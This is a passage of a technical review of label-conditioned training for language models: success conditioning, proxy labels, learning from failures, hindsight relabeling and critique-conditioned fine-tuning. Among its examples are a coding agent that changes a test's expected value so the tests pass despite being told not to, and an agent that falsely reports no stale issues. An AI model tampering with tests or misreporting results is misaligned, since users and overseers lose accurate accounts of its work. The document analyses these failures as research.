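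Russo generalizes the comparison. The highest probability a policy can give to an action that originally had probability δ shrinks in proportion to √δ under a fixed chi-squared limit, and to 1/log(1/δ) under a fixed Kullback–Leibler limit. For an action that occurred once in a million attempts, those expressions are 0.001 and about 0.07. Success conditioning is therefore good at reducing bad actions, but it does little to promote a good action that is very rare in the data.

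### When the label is a proxy

So far, the label has recorded exactly what the developer wants. Suppose instead that it records something related, such as a labeller's approval. Russo compares the true gain from conditioning on this proxy with the gain from conditioning on the real goal:

proxy gain / faithful gain = √(I_proxy / I_true) × correlation

The correlation is between the proxy advantage and the true advantage across the actions of π₀. Conditioning on a proxy can therefore improve the policy more than conditioning on the real goal does, if the proxy separates actions more sharply and ranks them nearly the same way. If the correlation is negative, conditioning on the proxy makes the policy worse.

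In the Australia example, conditioning on correctness itself would raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, a gain of 40 points. The action-influence of correctness is 0.667 and that of the hurried labeller's mark is 0.108, so the square root of their ratio is 0.403. Multiplying this by the correlation, 0.349, gives 0.141, and 14.1% of 40 points is the 5.6-point rise found earlier. The labeller's approval rate rises from 64% to 70.9%, a relative increase of 10.8%, which equals the mark's action-influence, as the identity requires. A developer who checked only the amount of policy change would therefore learn about approval but not about accuracy.

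A common proxy is to label an attempt a success when its numerical score is above a cut-off. Russo also describes a faithful alternative, which scales the score to lie between 0 and 1 and marks each attempt successful with that probability. The chance of success then equals the average scaled score, and the guarantee applies. In the gambling game of the previous section, these labels would raise the average return only from −2.17 to about −1.69.

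To show what a threshold does instead, Russo uses a machine with 100 arms, which the recorded player chose equally often. Ninety-nine ordinary arms each have an average reward of 0.5, with most rewards near 0 or 1. One special arm averages 0.9, and its rewards are rarely far from that. The ordinary arms' reward distributions differ slightly in shape in Russo's example. For simplicity, the table uses Beta(0.5, 0.5) for all of them and keeps Russo's Beta(18, 2) for the special arm.

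| What counts as success | Special arm succeeds | Ordinary arm succeeds | Special arm's new share | New average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The average before conditioning is 0.504. A cut-off at 0.8 does better than the faithful label because the reliable arm nearly always clears it and the erratic arms usually don't. At 0.99, the reliable arm hardly ever qualifies while the erratic arms occasionally do, so the policy ends up worse than before conditioning. Russo's curves also show that fairly high thresholds help and extreme ones harm.

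A strict threshold also makes the method much less conservative. If one attempt in a thousand meets the threshold, conditioning can make an action up to a thousand times as common. The policy may then change a great deal in whatever direction raises the proxy score.

### Text has no luck of its own

In a game of chance, a model can copy the actions in successful attempts but not the luck, so it will visit different states from those in the successes it learned from. When a language model writes, the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token, so a model that copies successful texts exactly will write each one as often as it appeared among the successes.

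If the label is then a fixed function of the finished text, as with a program that checks a numerical answer, one round of exact copying succeeds every time, provided that success was possible at all. The slow progress of the two-armed example can't occur between complete answers that such a program marks. (An agent that consults a live website or a human user is a different case, because their replies bring chance back in.)

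The remaining noise comes from the labeller. A tired labeller may pass one answer 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, much like the two arms. This random inconsistency makes copying slow but leaves its direction right, whereas a labeller's consistent preference for confident prose changes the direction.

### Errors with heavy tails

The size of the labeller's errors also matters, especially how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as the sum of true quality and an error, and ask what happens to average quality when a developer keeps only answers scoring above a threshold t and raises t without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

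They prove that average quality falls back to its level before any selection if these conditions hold:

- Quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. When the sum of two such errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is.
- Very high quality is much rarer than very large error. Formally, for some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(quality > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero.

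Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and the error exceeds 10 once in a thousand answers. Quality exceeds 10 with a probability of less than 1 in 10²³. An answer that scores above 10 therefore almost certainly does so because of error, and its score provides almost no information about its quality.

The result reverses when the error has a thin tail, meaning one that falls faster than any exponential. Average quality then grows without bound as t rises, provided the error is independent of quality and quality has no upper limit. For example, when quality and error are both standard normal, an answer with a score of 10 has an expected quality of 5.

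Both theorems describe a limit, and a cut-off that keeps the best tenth of answers may be far from it. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models (the networks that supply scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback), one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores were roughly normal for 16,000 texts from a chat model, but harder to classify for random tokens. The smaller model's scores for random tokens were roughly normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest scores, on text the chat model would almost never write. Heavy tails therefore don't look like the main danger in these two models.

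The independence condition is more doubtful. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error has a thin tail and averages zero at every level of quality, so the score passes the usual checks. But only answers of middling quality have any error, and they supply nearly all the extreme scores. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected answers goes to zero, the same as without selection. A labeller who is lenient towards one style of answer makes errors that depend on the answer in a similar way. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why earlier experiments found that true quality declined under strong optimisation even though reward models appear to have thin tails.

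### Contrasting failures with successes

Success conditioning makes no direct use of failures beyond leaving them out. The failures have a distribution of their own:

π₋(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × (1 − Q(s,a)) / (1 − V(s))

Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, ask when it pays to train against them. They pair each success a₊ with a failure a₋ from the same prompt and minimise the average of

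max(0, δ + log π(a₋|s) − log π(a₊|s)) − λ log π(a₊|s)

The first part is zero once the success's log-probability exceeds the failure's by a margin δ. The second part is ordinary copying with weight λ. A reweighted version replaces π with π/π₀ in the first part, so the margin applies to the change from the old policy.

Their main theorem concerns single choices, and for a language model a complete answer can count as one choice. If λ and δ are large enough, the combined loss does at least as well as success conditioning. It does strictly better exactly when the actions that can succeed differ in how often they do. When every action has some chance of success, both versions arrive at

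π = π₊ + (π₊ − π₋)/λ

The policy starts from the copied successes and moves further away from the failures. This step raises the success rate by the variance of Q under π₀ divided by λV(1 − V).

In the two-arm example, π₊ chooses the better arm 50.5% of the time and π₋ chooses it 49.5% of the time. With λ = 1 and a margin of at least 0.06, that share rises to 51.5% and the success rate to 0.50015, which is three times the improvement from copying alone. With λ = 0.1 and a margin of at least 0.43, the share is 60.5%, and one round closes 21% of the gap, compared with 1% for copying alone. The formula holds in this example as long as λ is above about 0.02.

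If the margin δ is below log(0.505/0.495), about 0.02, the combined loss does worse than copying successes, whatever the value of λ. In 49% of the pairs that compare the two arms, the worse arm won and the better one lost by chance. Once the better arm is ahead by the margin, the pairs that favour it have no further effect, but the misleading pairs still reduce its lead. Without the reweighting, and with little or no copying in the mixture, the result can do worse than the original policy.

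Contrast also adds nothing when the label is a fixed function of the answer. No answer then appears among both the successes and the failures, so copying the successes already gives a success rate of 100%. The theorem doesn't extend to multi-step tasks with randomness between steps. Sarangi and Sinha construct such a task in which the combined loss does worse than copying for every finite λ and every margin.

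The experimenters tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, with 8,000 instructions. A reward model scored the model's own answers. The experimenters converted each score into a success probability between 0.05 and 0.95, then used that probability to label the answer a success or a failure at random. Each instruction had four successes and four failures. On held-out instructions, the average success probability was 0.525 for the original model, 0.547 after copying successes, 0.592 with the plain contrast and 0.636 with the reweighted contrast. Direct preference optimisation, a standard method that also learns from pairs of answers, reached 0.588.

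These gains support using failures, but they only partly match the theory. The best setting had λ = 0, which means no copying, whereas the theorem about beating success conditioning requires a large λ. When the margin was ten times larger and λ was still zero, the reweighted model fell to 0.509, below the original, although another theorem in the paper shows that the exact reweighted solution does at least as well as the original policy for every λ and δ. At λ = 16 the results were close to those of plain copying, as expected from the formula.

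The same reward model supplied the training labels and the final scores, so the experiment measured how well each method satisfied the labeller and did not include a labeller-error test. A second experiment, on document search, came closer to one because a reranking model supplied the labels and the dataset had separate relevance judgements. Some settings with a small margin and little copying retrieved more of the relevant passages but earned low rewards from the labeller. The two measures also differ in how they sample the model's output, so the gap isn't purely labeller error. Neither experiment included a new-situation test or a contrary-context test.

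The label-removal test doesn't apply to these models, because they learned from selected answers with no label in the input. A perfect conditional learner would lose all of its gain without the label, as in the Australia example.

### Finite data and real networks

The guarantee that copying successes never does harm assumes exact probabilities. With 1,000 recorded successes from the two arms, the better arm's share has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while the shift to detect is half a point. About 38% of the time, the sample would contain more successes from the worse arm, and a model that copied it faithfully would get slightly worse. Copying also can't make an answer more likely if it is missing from the sample, and an answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries has a 61% chance of being absent from 500 samples. Repeated rounds don't fix this by themselves, because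 nothing in the method forces the model to try new things.

Russo gives one bound for imperfect learning. If there is no environmental luck and the model's loss on successful texts exceeds the lowest possible loss by Δ, its success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most √(Δ/2). An excess of 0.02 per answer allows a difference of 10 percentage points. But Δ adds up over the tokens of an answer, so an excess of 0.001 per token over 500 tokens allows a difference of 50 points, which is little reassurance. The bound also takes Δ as given, so a developer can't use it to work out how much data would make Δ small, or what will happen on kinds of prompts missing from the data.

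The exact results assume that the policy can be set separately for each state, as in a table with one row per prompt. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, and Sarangi and Sinha note that a change at one state then affects the others. This sharing could help if it keeps the network from learning the hurried labeller's taste for confident prose, but it could equally spread that taste to subjects that nobody labelled.

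## Hindsight relabeling: rewriting the task to fit the result

An agent that learns by copying its successes may fail every attempt at a hard task. Every attempt then gets the same bad label, and the agent learns nothing because it has no successes to copy. Hindsight relabeling keeps each failed attempt and replaces its goal with one that the attempt did achieve.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) explains the idea with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it how to hit that spot.

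### One attempt, two goals

In their simplest test, an agent has to turn a starting string of bits into a target string by flipping one bit per action. It receives a reward of −1 for each step that doesn't reach the target and 0 for the step that does. Suppose the start is 000 and the target is A = 110. The agent flips the third bit and then the first, and ends at B = 101.

| Step | Change | Reward if the goal is A (110) | Reward if the goal is B (101) |
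|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 → 001 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 001 → 101 | −1 | 0 |

With A as the goal, the rewards don't show that either step was useful. With B as the goal, the second step earns the best possible reward. The program stores and trains on both versions, which is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the environment responds. The network receives the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching 101 can help it reach 110 later.

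A standard Q-learning agent solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits without relabeling, but up to 50 bits with it. There are about 10¹⁵ possible 50-bit strings, so a random attempt almost never hits the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. The learning algorithm alone solved none of these tasks, but with relabeling it solved all three almost perfectly.

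The data still records the miss at A. Some newer methods also keep failures in the data. For example, *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) scores a language model's answer under both the original instruction and a rewritten one, and trains on both scores.

### When the agent only copies

A simpler method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, drops the rewards and trains the agent to imitate each attempt as if the result it reached had been the goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that this method never treats the failure to reach the original goal as evidence against the actions. The agent above would learn that flipping the third bit is a good way to reach 101, but not that it is a bad way to reach 110.

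Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that such copying can make an agent worse at a task it already does well. They split the method into two steps, first averaging the agent's behaviour over all the tasks it was attempting and then applying success conditioning to that average. The second step always helps, but the averaging can reduce performance by more than the second step improves it.

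Suppose an agent faces two tasks, blue and green, equally often and has two actions, L and R. Only L can produce blue. L produces green 30% of the time and R produces it 40% of the time (these two rates come from one of Eysenbach and colleagues' examples, and the rest is simplified). The agent already chooses the best action for each task, L for blue and R for green. In 100 attempts at each task, it produces green 30 times by accident while trying for blue and 40 times on purpose. Relabeling treats all 70 as examples of how to get green. An agent that copies them chooses L for green 43% of the time, and its success rate on green falls from 40% to about 36%. Another round lowers it to 33%, and further rounds push it towards 30%, the rate when the agent always chooses L, the wrong action for green.

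Russo's guarantee still holds, because it compares the new policy with the behaviour in the data, which now mixes both tasks and gets green 35% of the time. Copying does better than that mixture but worse than the agent used to do when asked for green, and more data would not help.

Eysenbach and colleagues correct the method by training a second model to imitate all the actions without the task as an input. They divide the copied policy by this second model, then multiply the agent's old policy for the task by the ratio. In the example the ratios are 0.86 for L and 1.14 for R, so an agent that always chose R for green continues to do so. Their convergence proof also restricts which attempts one task may borrow from another, but they found this restriction unnecessary in practice. On standard goal-reaching benchmarks, the correction's median gain was only 3%. The median gain was 149% when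 they skewed the data towards certain actions and 62% when they skewed it towards certain goals. Plain copying looked safe on the original benchmarks partly because their data happened to be nearly balanced.

### Instructions in place of goals

In a language model, the instruction can serve as the goal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method based on this idea, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*. They asked FLAN-T5, an instruction-following model, to "generate a correct answer" to reasoning puzzles and checked its answers against a key. When an answer was wrong, they changed the instruction to ask for a wrong answer. They then trained the model on all the pairs of instructions and answers. Across 12 tasks, the larger model averaged about 68%, against 56% for the same procedure with only correct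 answers and 35% for a standard reinforcement learning method.

The rewritten instruction here only grades the answer, so it works like the "Quality: bad" label in the Australia example. Chain of Hindsight, covered in the next section, also attaches ratings but leaves the task unchanged.

### AgentHER: finding a request that the failure satisfies

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, returns to the original idea and rewrites the task itself. The method takes failed runs of language-model agents, which browse websites or call online services over many steps, and looks for a request that each run would have satisfied. It has four stages:

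1. A failure detector classifies what went wrong. It discards runs with nothing to recover and runs with major errors, such as invented observations, and gives the rest a weight for severity.
2. An outcome extractor lists what the agent actually found or did.
3. A relabeller, GPT-4o-mini, writes a natural-sounding request that fits this list. A verifier from a different developer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then checks the request against the full run.
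4. A program turns each accepted pair into training data. One format is an ordinary demonstration. Another is a preference pair, which teaches the model that the run belongs with the new request rather than the old one.

The relabeller gets up to three tries. Both models must normally accept the request, but the algorithm can fall back on a request that only the relabeller rated. Processing 3,000 failed runs cost about three dollars.

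Ding tested the resulting models on web tasks (WebArena) kept out of the training data and on a benchmark of online services (ToolBench). These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

| Training data | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.2% | 44.6% |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% | 54.8% |
| Failures marked as failed attempts | 14.5% | 55.6% |
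| Successes only | 17.8% | 61.2% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% | 72.6% |

Across four models, AgentHER beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Marking the failures as failures, which is a plain quality label, helped very little by comparison. AgentHER also filters the runs and adds preference pairs, so relabeling may not account for all of the difference. In another variant, Ding attached random requests to the runs, and the model still reached 20.4% on WebArena. So some of the advantage over successes alone doesn't depend on the new request fitting the run.

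Human raters judged 97.1% of a sample of accepted WebArena pairs to be valid, but one of Ding's examples suggests that this figure may be too high. A user asked which open issues in a software project had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for the recently updated ones, got 8, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found." The report was wrong, because the other three issues were stale. The relabeller changed the request to one for a list of all open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it because the full list had appeared during the run, even though the agent's final answer still counted only eight issues.

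### BREW: from a warning to a recommendation

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) use relabeling without training the model. Their agent keeps a written collection of lessons and looks them up when it starts a new task. A language model summarises a failed run and writes a task that the observed behaviour would have solved. The agent then attempts the new task from scratch, and a grader marks the result. About half of the failed runs became passes this way.

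A fresh attempt is a stricter check than a second reader's opinion, but the samples were tiny. OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, had only about ten failed runs to relabel. With the best version of the method, relabeling raised success from 56.8% to 61.7% on OSWorld and from 59.1% to 62.5% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. Building the collection with relabeling took about 40% more model calls, and some of the gain may come from the extra runs.

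Kirtania and colleagues explain the gain by how the lessons are written. The model that writes them is given each run together with its pass or fail mark. For a failed run, it writes that "this approach does not work". When the same behaviour passes under a new task, it recommends the approach for tasks of that kind, even though the behaviour itself has not improved.

### A true description can leave out the judgement

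A label can describe an attempt or evaluate it. "List all open issues" describes what an agent did, while "good" or "failed attempt" compares it with a standard. A return label is also evaluative, since more reward is supposed to be better. Hindsight relabeling replaces an evaluation with a description, which can be accurate without indicating whether the task was worth doing.

Consider an invented case. A user tells a coding agent to repair a function so that its tests pass, and not to touch the tests. The agent leaves the function broken and changes the expected value in a test from 12 to 15. All the tests now pass, but the attempt fails because it broke the user's condition. A relabeller could attach either of these requests:

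> Change the expected value in the test from 12 to 15.

> Make all the tests pass.

Both are true of the run. Training on the narrow request teaches a harmless skill, since people sometimes need to correct a test. It may even teach the model to associate the edit with an explicit request for it. But it doesn't teach the model why the edit was a bad answer to the original user.

The broad request does more damage because it makes the shortcut a correct response to something people ask every day. Suppose the training data contain 60 honest repairs and 30 of these edits, all under the words "Make all the tests pass." A model that fits the data perfectly will tamper with the test a third of the time when given that request, even though every label accurately describes what happened.

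AgentHER's checks could easily let this run through. Its failure detector treats broken conditions as minor errors, and its relabeller may drop whatever condition the run didn't meet. In one of Ding's examples, the agent couldn't find a Michelin-starred restaurant, so the new request leaves out the star. That is sensible for a restaurant search, but dropping "do not touch the tests" removes the only words that made the behaviour unacceptable. The verifier checks whether the run supports every claim in the new request, and the human raters answered much the same question without seeing the original request.

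The preference pairs are a partial defence. They make the edit less likely under the original request, where the user explicitly forbade it, but don't help when another user doesn't think to forbid it.

Users can decide what is worth doing, and an agent that reliably does what they ask is valuable. That is enough when a request spells out everything that matters, but most requests don't say which methods are acceptable, and an agent should refuse some requests. Hindsight relabeling would turn a run that gathered strangers' home addresses into a good example of how to fulfill a request for them. A developer could check whether the method and the new request are acceptable, but that would again require evaluation by a labeller who can make mistakes.

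None of these studies trained a model on relabelled shortcuts and counted how often the shortcuts came back, so the studies don't show how far a real network would spread them.

### The four tests

AgentHER tests whether competence carries over to a new situation. Ding trained Qwen2.5-7B only on web tasks and tested it on ToolBench, where it reached 66.6%, compared with 57.1% after training on successful web runs alone. The skill transferred to a different kind of work, but the experiment didn't measure whether any sense of acceptable methods transferred with it.

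Ding also varied the error rate of the labels, which is a partial labeller-error test. Removing the confidence filter raised the share of invalid pairs from 2.9% to 15.0% and lowered success on WebArena from 26.5% to 22.3%. Bad descriptions therefore reduce performance, but the experiment can't show whether the model follows an accurate description or a norm when the two conflict. None of the studies ran a contrary-context test, such as filling the agent's history with shortcuts before giving it an ordinary request.

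The label-removal test is hard to apply here because the label is the task, and an agent with no task has nothing to do. The closest equivalent comes from robotics. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model coach a robot policy in a simulated kitchen by naming the next step whenever the robot chose its next movements. They kept the runs that completed the whole task, replaced the coach's hints with the original instruction, and trained the policy on the result. Without the coach, success on 18 long tasks rose from 47.4% to 59.3%, compared with 51.9% after training on the robot's own unaided successes. The robot therefore kept the benefit of the hints after they were removed. But a hint about the next step is not a quality label, and the relabelled instruction was the task that the developers had wanted all along.

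## Fine-tuning on rated answers, from Good and Bad to written critiques

Hindsight relabeling makes use of a bad attempt by changing the task. A developer who already has ratings of a model's answers can keep the task the same and add the ratings to the input. This is conditional training applied to fine-tuning, the shorter stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The first methods used single words as labels. Later ones use written critiques, and some show the feedback to the model only during training.

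### Chain of Hindsight

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put a bad answer and a good answer to the same question into one training sequence. An invented example would be:

> What is the capital of Australia? Bad: Sydney. Good: Canberra.

In plain conditional training, the model sees each answer alone with its label. Here it sees the worse answer before it predicts the better one, so it can learn from the difference. The wording templates vary with the task, and some put the good answer first. After training, the developer prompts the model with only a positive label such as "Good".

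The loss counts the answers and ignores the labels:

loss = − Σ m_i log p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1})

Here m_i is 1 if token x_i belongs to an answer and 0 if it belongs to the feedback. Liu and colleagues found that counting the feedback tokens in the training loss interferes with generation when the model is used.

Putting both answers in one sequence lets the model copy from the first when it predicts the second. In the dialogue data, the good and bad replies to a message are often nearly the same. If two replies of 50 tokens differ in only three, the model can predict the other 47 by copying and get a low loss without learning what makes a reply good. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hide a random 0% to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. They don't report a run without this masking, so its effect is unknown.

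The Chain of Hindsight study fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three sets of human comparisons: 19,578 pairs of answers to questions, a large set of dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Then 75 hired raters compared summaries from different models. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of comparisons that Chain of Hindsight won, followed by the percentage it lost. The rest were ties.

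| Opponent | Accuracy | Coherence | Coverage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label conditioning | 38.4 – 26.7 | 44.6 – 32.5 | 43.8 – 29.5 | 42.3 – 29.6 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 38.7 – 31.8 | 47.9 – 31.6 | 49.2 – 28.9 | 45.3 – 30.8 |

The varied wording of the labels contributed little to these wins. When Liu and colleagues used only plain good and bad labels, the resulting model tied with the full method in 74% of judges' comparisons and still beat reinforcement learning by 42.4% to 32.1%. Model size mattered more. The smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with ordinary fine-tuning.

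The model also learned to apply the label relative to its previous answer. When asked for a summary and then twice for a better one, it improved on its previous attempt, while the model trained by reinforcement learning did not.

### What a preference win measures

The judges' instructions came from the same projects that collected the training ratings, so a win shows that the model satisfies the kind of labeller it learned from. That is the usual aim of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the norm or the labeller's taste.

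Accuracy is the most informative of the three criteria, because a judge can check a summary against the post. Chain of Hindsight's lead over reinforcement learning was smallest on accuracy, at 7 points, compared with 16 for coherence and 20 for coverage. For dialogues, the judges had no source text to check against. Their instructions described a helpful conversation as one with active listening, empathy and progress towards a solution, and did not mention factual correctness.

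A model can win such comparisons while becoming less truthful. In the Australia example, one network linked the good label only to a confident tone. Suppose the hurried labeller compares one of its answers with one from the untuned model, marks each good or bad at the usual rates, and prefers the one with the better mark. The tone-only network's answers are marked good 67.1% of the time, and the untuned model's 64%. The network therefore wins 0.671 × 0.36, or 24.1%, of the comparisons and loses 0.64 × 0.329, or 21.1%. It wins more often than it loses, even though only 55.6% of its answers are correct, compared with 60% of the untuned model's.

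### Scores, sources and learned tokens

The label can also be a number. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, used a reward model to score about 100,000 answers, rescaled the scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and placed each score in front of its answer. When generating new answers, they asked the model for a score of 5, although most training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5. This worked well, and it resembles asking a Decision Transformer for an unusually high return.

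In one example, asked how to improve time management, the model gave a useful list of steps when conditioned on a score of 5. At 0 it replied with a short question, and at −5 it wrote a garbled request for Python code. It had apparently learned to associate the lowest scores with irrelevant text rather than with plausible but bad advice.

On 160 test prompts, GPT-4 gave the score-conditioned model an average of 7.06 out of 10 and a model trained by reinforcement learning 7.02. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 6.45, and training only on answers with above-average scores reached 6.05. Human reviewers also rated the first two models about equal. But Hu and colleagues asked them to judge richness, clarity and friendliness and to ignore truthfulness, because the reward model's training data emphasised helpfulness. A false answer could therefore have ranked highly if it was confident and friendly.

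Two other methods from 2023 changed what the label describes. SteerLM uses scores for several attributes instead of one overall score, and OpenChat labels each answer with the data source it came from. A source label is easy to get right, but it indicates quality only on average, so a model given the better source's label will also copy that source's mistakes.

A developer can also train the label instead of writing it by hand. In *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment*, Xue, Wang and Ji (2023) replaced phrases such as "A good summary is" with tokens whose numerical representations are learned during training. They started these tokens from the words "good" and "bad", trained them with the rest of the model frozen, and then trained everything together. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and evaluated its outputs with a separate reward model.

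A single learned token did about as well as the written phrase on dialogue. On summaries, its win rate minus its loss rate was −78 percentage points, compared with +7 for 100 learned tokens. The same ratings can therefore have very different effects depending on the form of the label. The reward model was trained on the same data as the models it judged, so these figures also measure agreement with the labellers.

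### Written critiques as labels

One score can't distinguish an answer that is correct but long-winded from one that is short but full of typing errors. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use a written critique as the label instead. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy, and its target is

π(answer | question, critique) ∝ π₀(answer | question) × p(critique | question, answer)

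This is the conditioning formula from the first section with a critique in place of "good". The second factor is now the probability that the critic writes that critique. Luo and colleagues show that the equivalence with penalised reinforcement learning still holds. But reinforcement learning needs this probability, which nobody can calculate for a human critic, while next-token training needs only examples of critiques.

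The first stage of training is offline:

1. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model without instruction tuning, writes eight answers to each problem.
2. The developers discard problems on which all eight answers are right or all are wrong. From the rest they keep one right answer and one wrong one.
3. A second model, GPT-5-nano, writes a critique of each answer.
4. The first model trains on each answer with its critique placed before the question.

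These critiques are closer to sets of ratings than to explanations. GPT-5-nano is instructed to sum up qualities such as correctness, rigour and clarity using only adjectives and adverbs, and not to say where an answer goes wrong. In a typical critique, it describes an answer as correct and clear but slightly verbose.

Luo and colleagues use both verifiers and numerical rewards in their experiment, although they present the method as working without either. To choose the pairs, they need to know which answers are right. They also give GPT-5-nano the correct final answer when it writes its critiques, and use numerical scores to determine which critiques count as positive.

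In the second, online stage, the developers pick a positive critique, and the model writes four answers with that critique in its input. GPT-5-nano then critiques each answer, and the model trains on the answer with the new critique. If the model was asked for a correct answer but wrote a wrong one, the training example now describes it as wrong. This resembles hindsight relabeling, but it changes the rating instead of the task.

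The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. Rejection sampling means fine-tuning only on correct answers.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critiques, offline only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
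| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, offline then online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Offline, learning from critiques did slightly worse than copying correct answers. With the online stage, learning from critiques matched the best reinforcement learning result on both sets. The differences of 0.3 points are too small to matter.

### What the model did with each critique

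Luo and colleagues also tested the offline model on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, with different critiques in the input. The original model scored 63.8% on this set.

| Critique in the input | Accuracy | Answers containing code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully positive | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, but with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
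| Fully negative | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The positive critique raised accuracy by about 5 points, while the negative one lowered it by 47. An exact conditional learner would gain much more from the positive critique, as it does whenever the labeller reliably checks the answer. The trained network could give a wrong answer without being able to solve the problem, but to give a right one it still had to solve it, and the label doesn't include a method.

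The first three critiques all describe the answer as correct, yet accuracy under them ranges from 68.5% down to 53.9%. If the model had treated "correct" as a separate requirement, complaints about style should have made little difference. It may instead have learned a general link between critical words and worse answers, or code it couldn't run may have introduced mistakes. With only one example of each kind of critique, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

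The response to critiques came from this training, not from a general tendency of language models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a related model without the critique training, scored between 76% and 78% whichever of the four critiques it received.

Luo and colleagues did not run a label-removal test, but they suggest an empty critique as a neutral condition for future work. A poor result seems likely because the offline data contains one wrong answer for every right one. If half of that data matched the fully positive row and half matched the fully negative one, the averaging rule from the first section would give an unlabelled accuracy of about 43%, far below the original model's.

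### Asking for concise answers

Some of the positive critiques praised answers for being concise. When the developers used these critiques in the online stage, the model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues think a feedback loop caused this. When asked for a concise answer, the model produced a short one, GPT-5-nano confirmed that it was concise, and training on that pair made the next answers even shorter.

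The model had learned to satisfy the easiest part of the label, brevity, because it can always stop sooner but can't always find the correct answer. Once the developers removed the critiques that mentioned length, answers grew steadily longer, as they did under GRPO. The developers had to correct the labels because the method doesn't distinguish traits that matter from traits that merely appear in the praise.

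A more favourable result comes from a comparison with GRPO, which trained directly on numerical scores that GPT-5-nano also gave each answer. The GRPO model scored higher than the critique-trained model but was no more accurate, so the extra points reflected something other than correctness. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that written feedback is harder to exploit. Like a labeller-error test, the comparison checks the labeller's opinion against the truth, but it uses overall averages and doesn't examine the answers that GPT-5-nano misjudged.

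They also tried cruder feedback, written like the reactions of an ordinary user who is pleased or confused. In one variant of the experiment, these reactions gave 32.8% on mathematics, compared with 35.3% for the usual critiques. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of feedback in the same response, so it had seen the correct answer when it wrote the user's reaction. The experiment therefore tests vague feedback more than mistaken feedback.

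### Using reward tokens to vary the attempts

Labels can also help reinforcement learning by making a model's attempts less alike. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and computes an advantage for each attempt:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all the attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often after fine-tuning on perfect demonstrations. A model that succeeds in 95% of its attempts will succeed in all five attempts in a group 77% of the time.

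Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, address this by using a high-reward token and a low-reward token as labels. They collected 800 successful and 800 failed runs of tasks that require several calls to software tools, held out a tenth, and fine-tuned a model on the rest with the matching token in each prompt. During reinforcement learning, each attempt receives one of the two tokens at random. If the model succeeds 95% of the time with the high token and 10% with the low one, the chance that five attempts all get the same reward is about 6% with random tokens, compared with 77% if every attempt gets the high token.

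These are the success rates on the test tasks:

| Fine-tuning data | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25% | 0% |
| Successes only | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successes only | GRPO with tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO with tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

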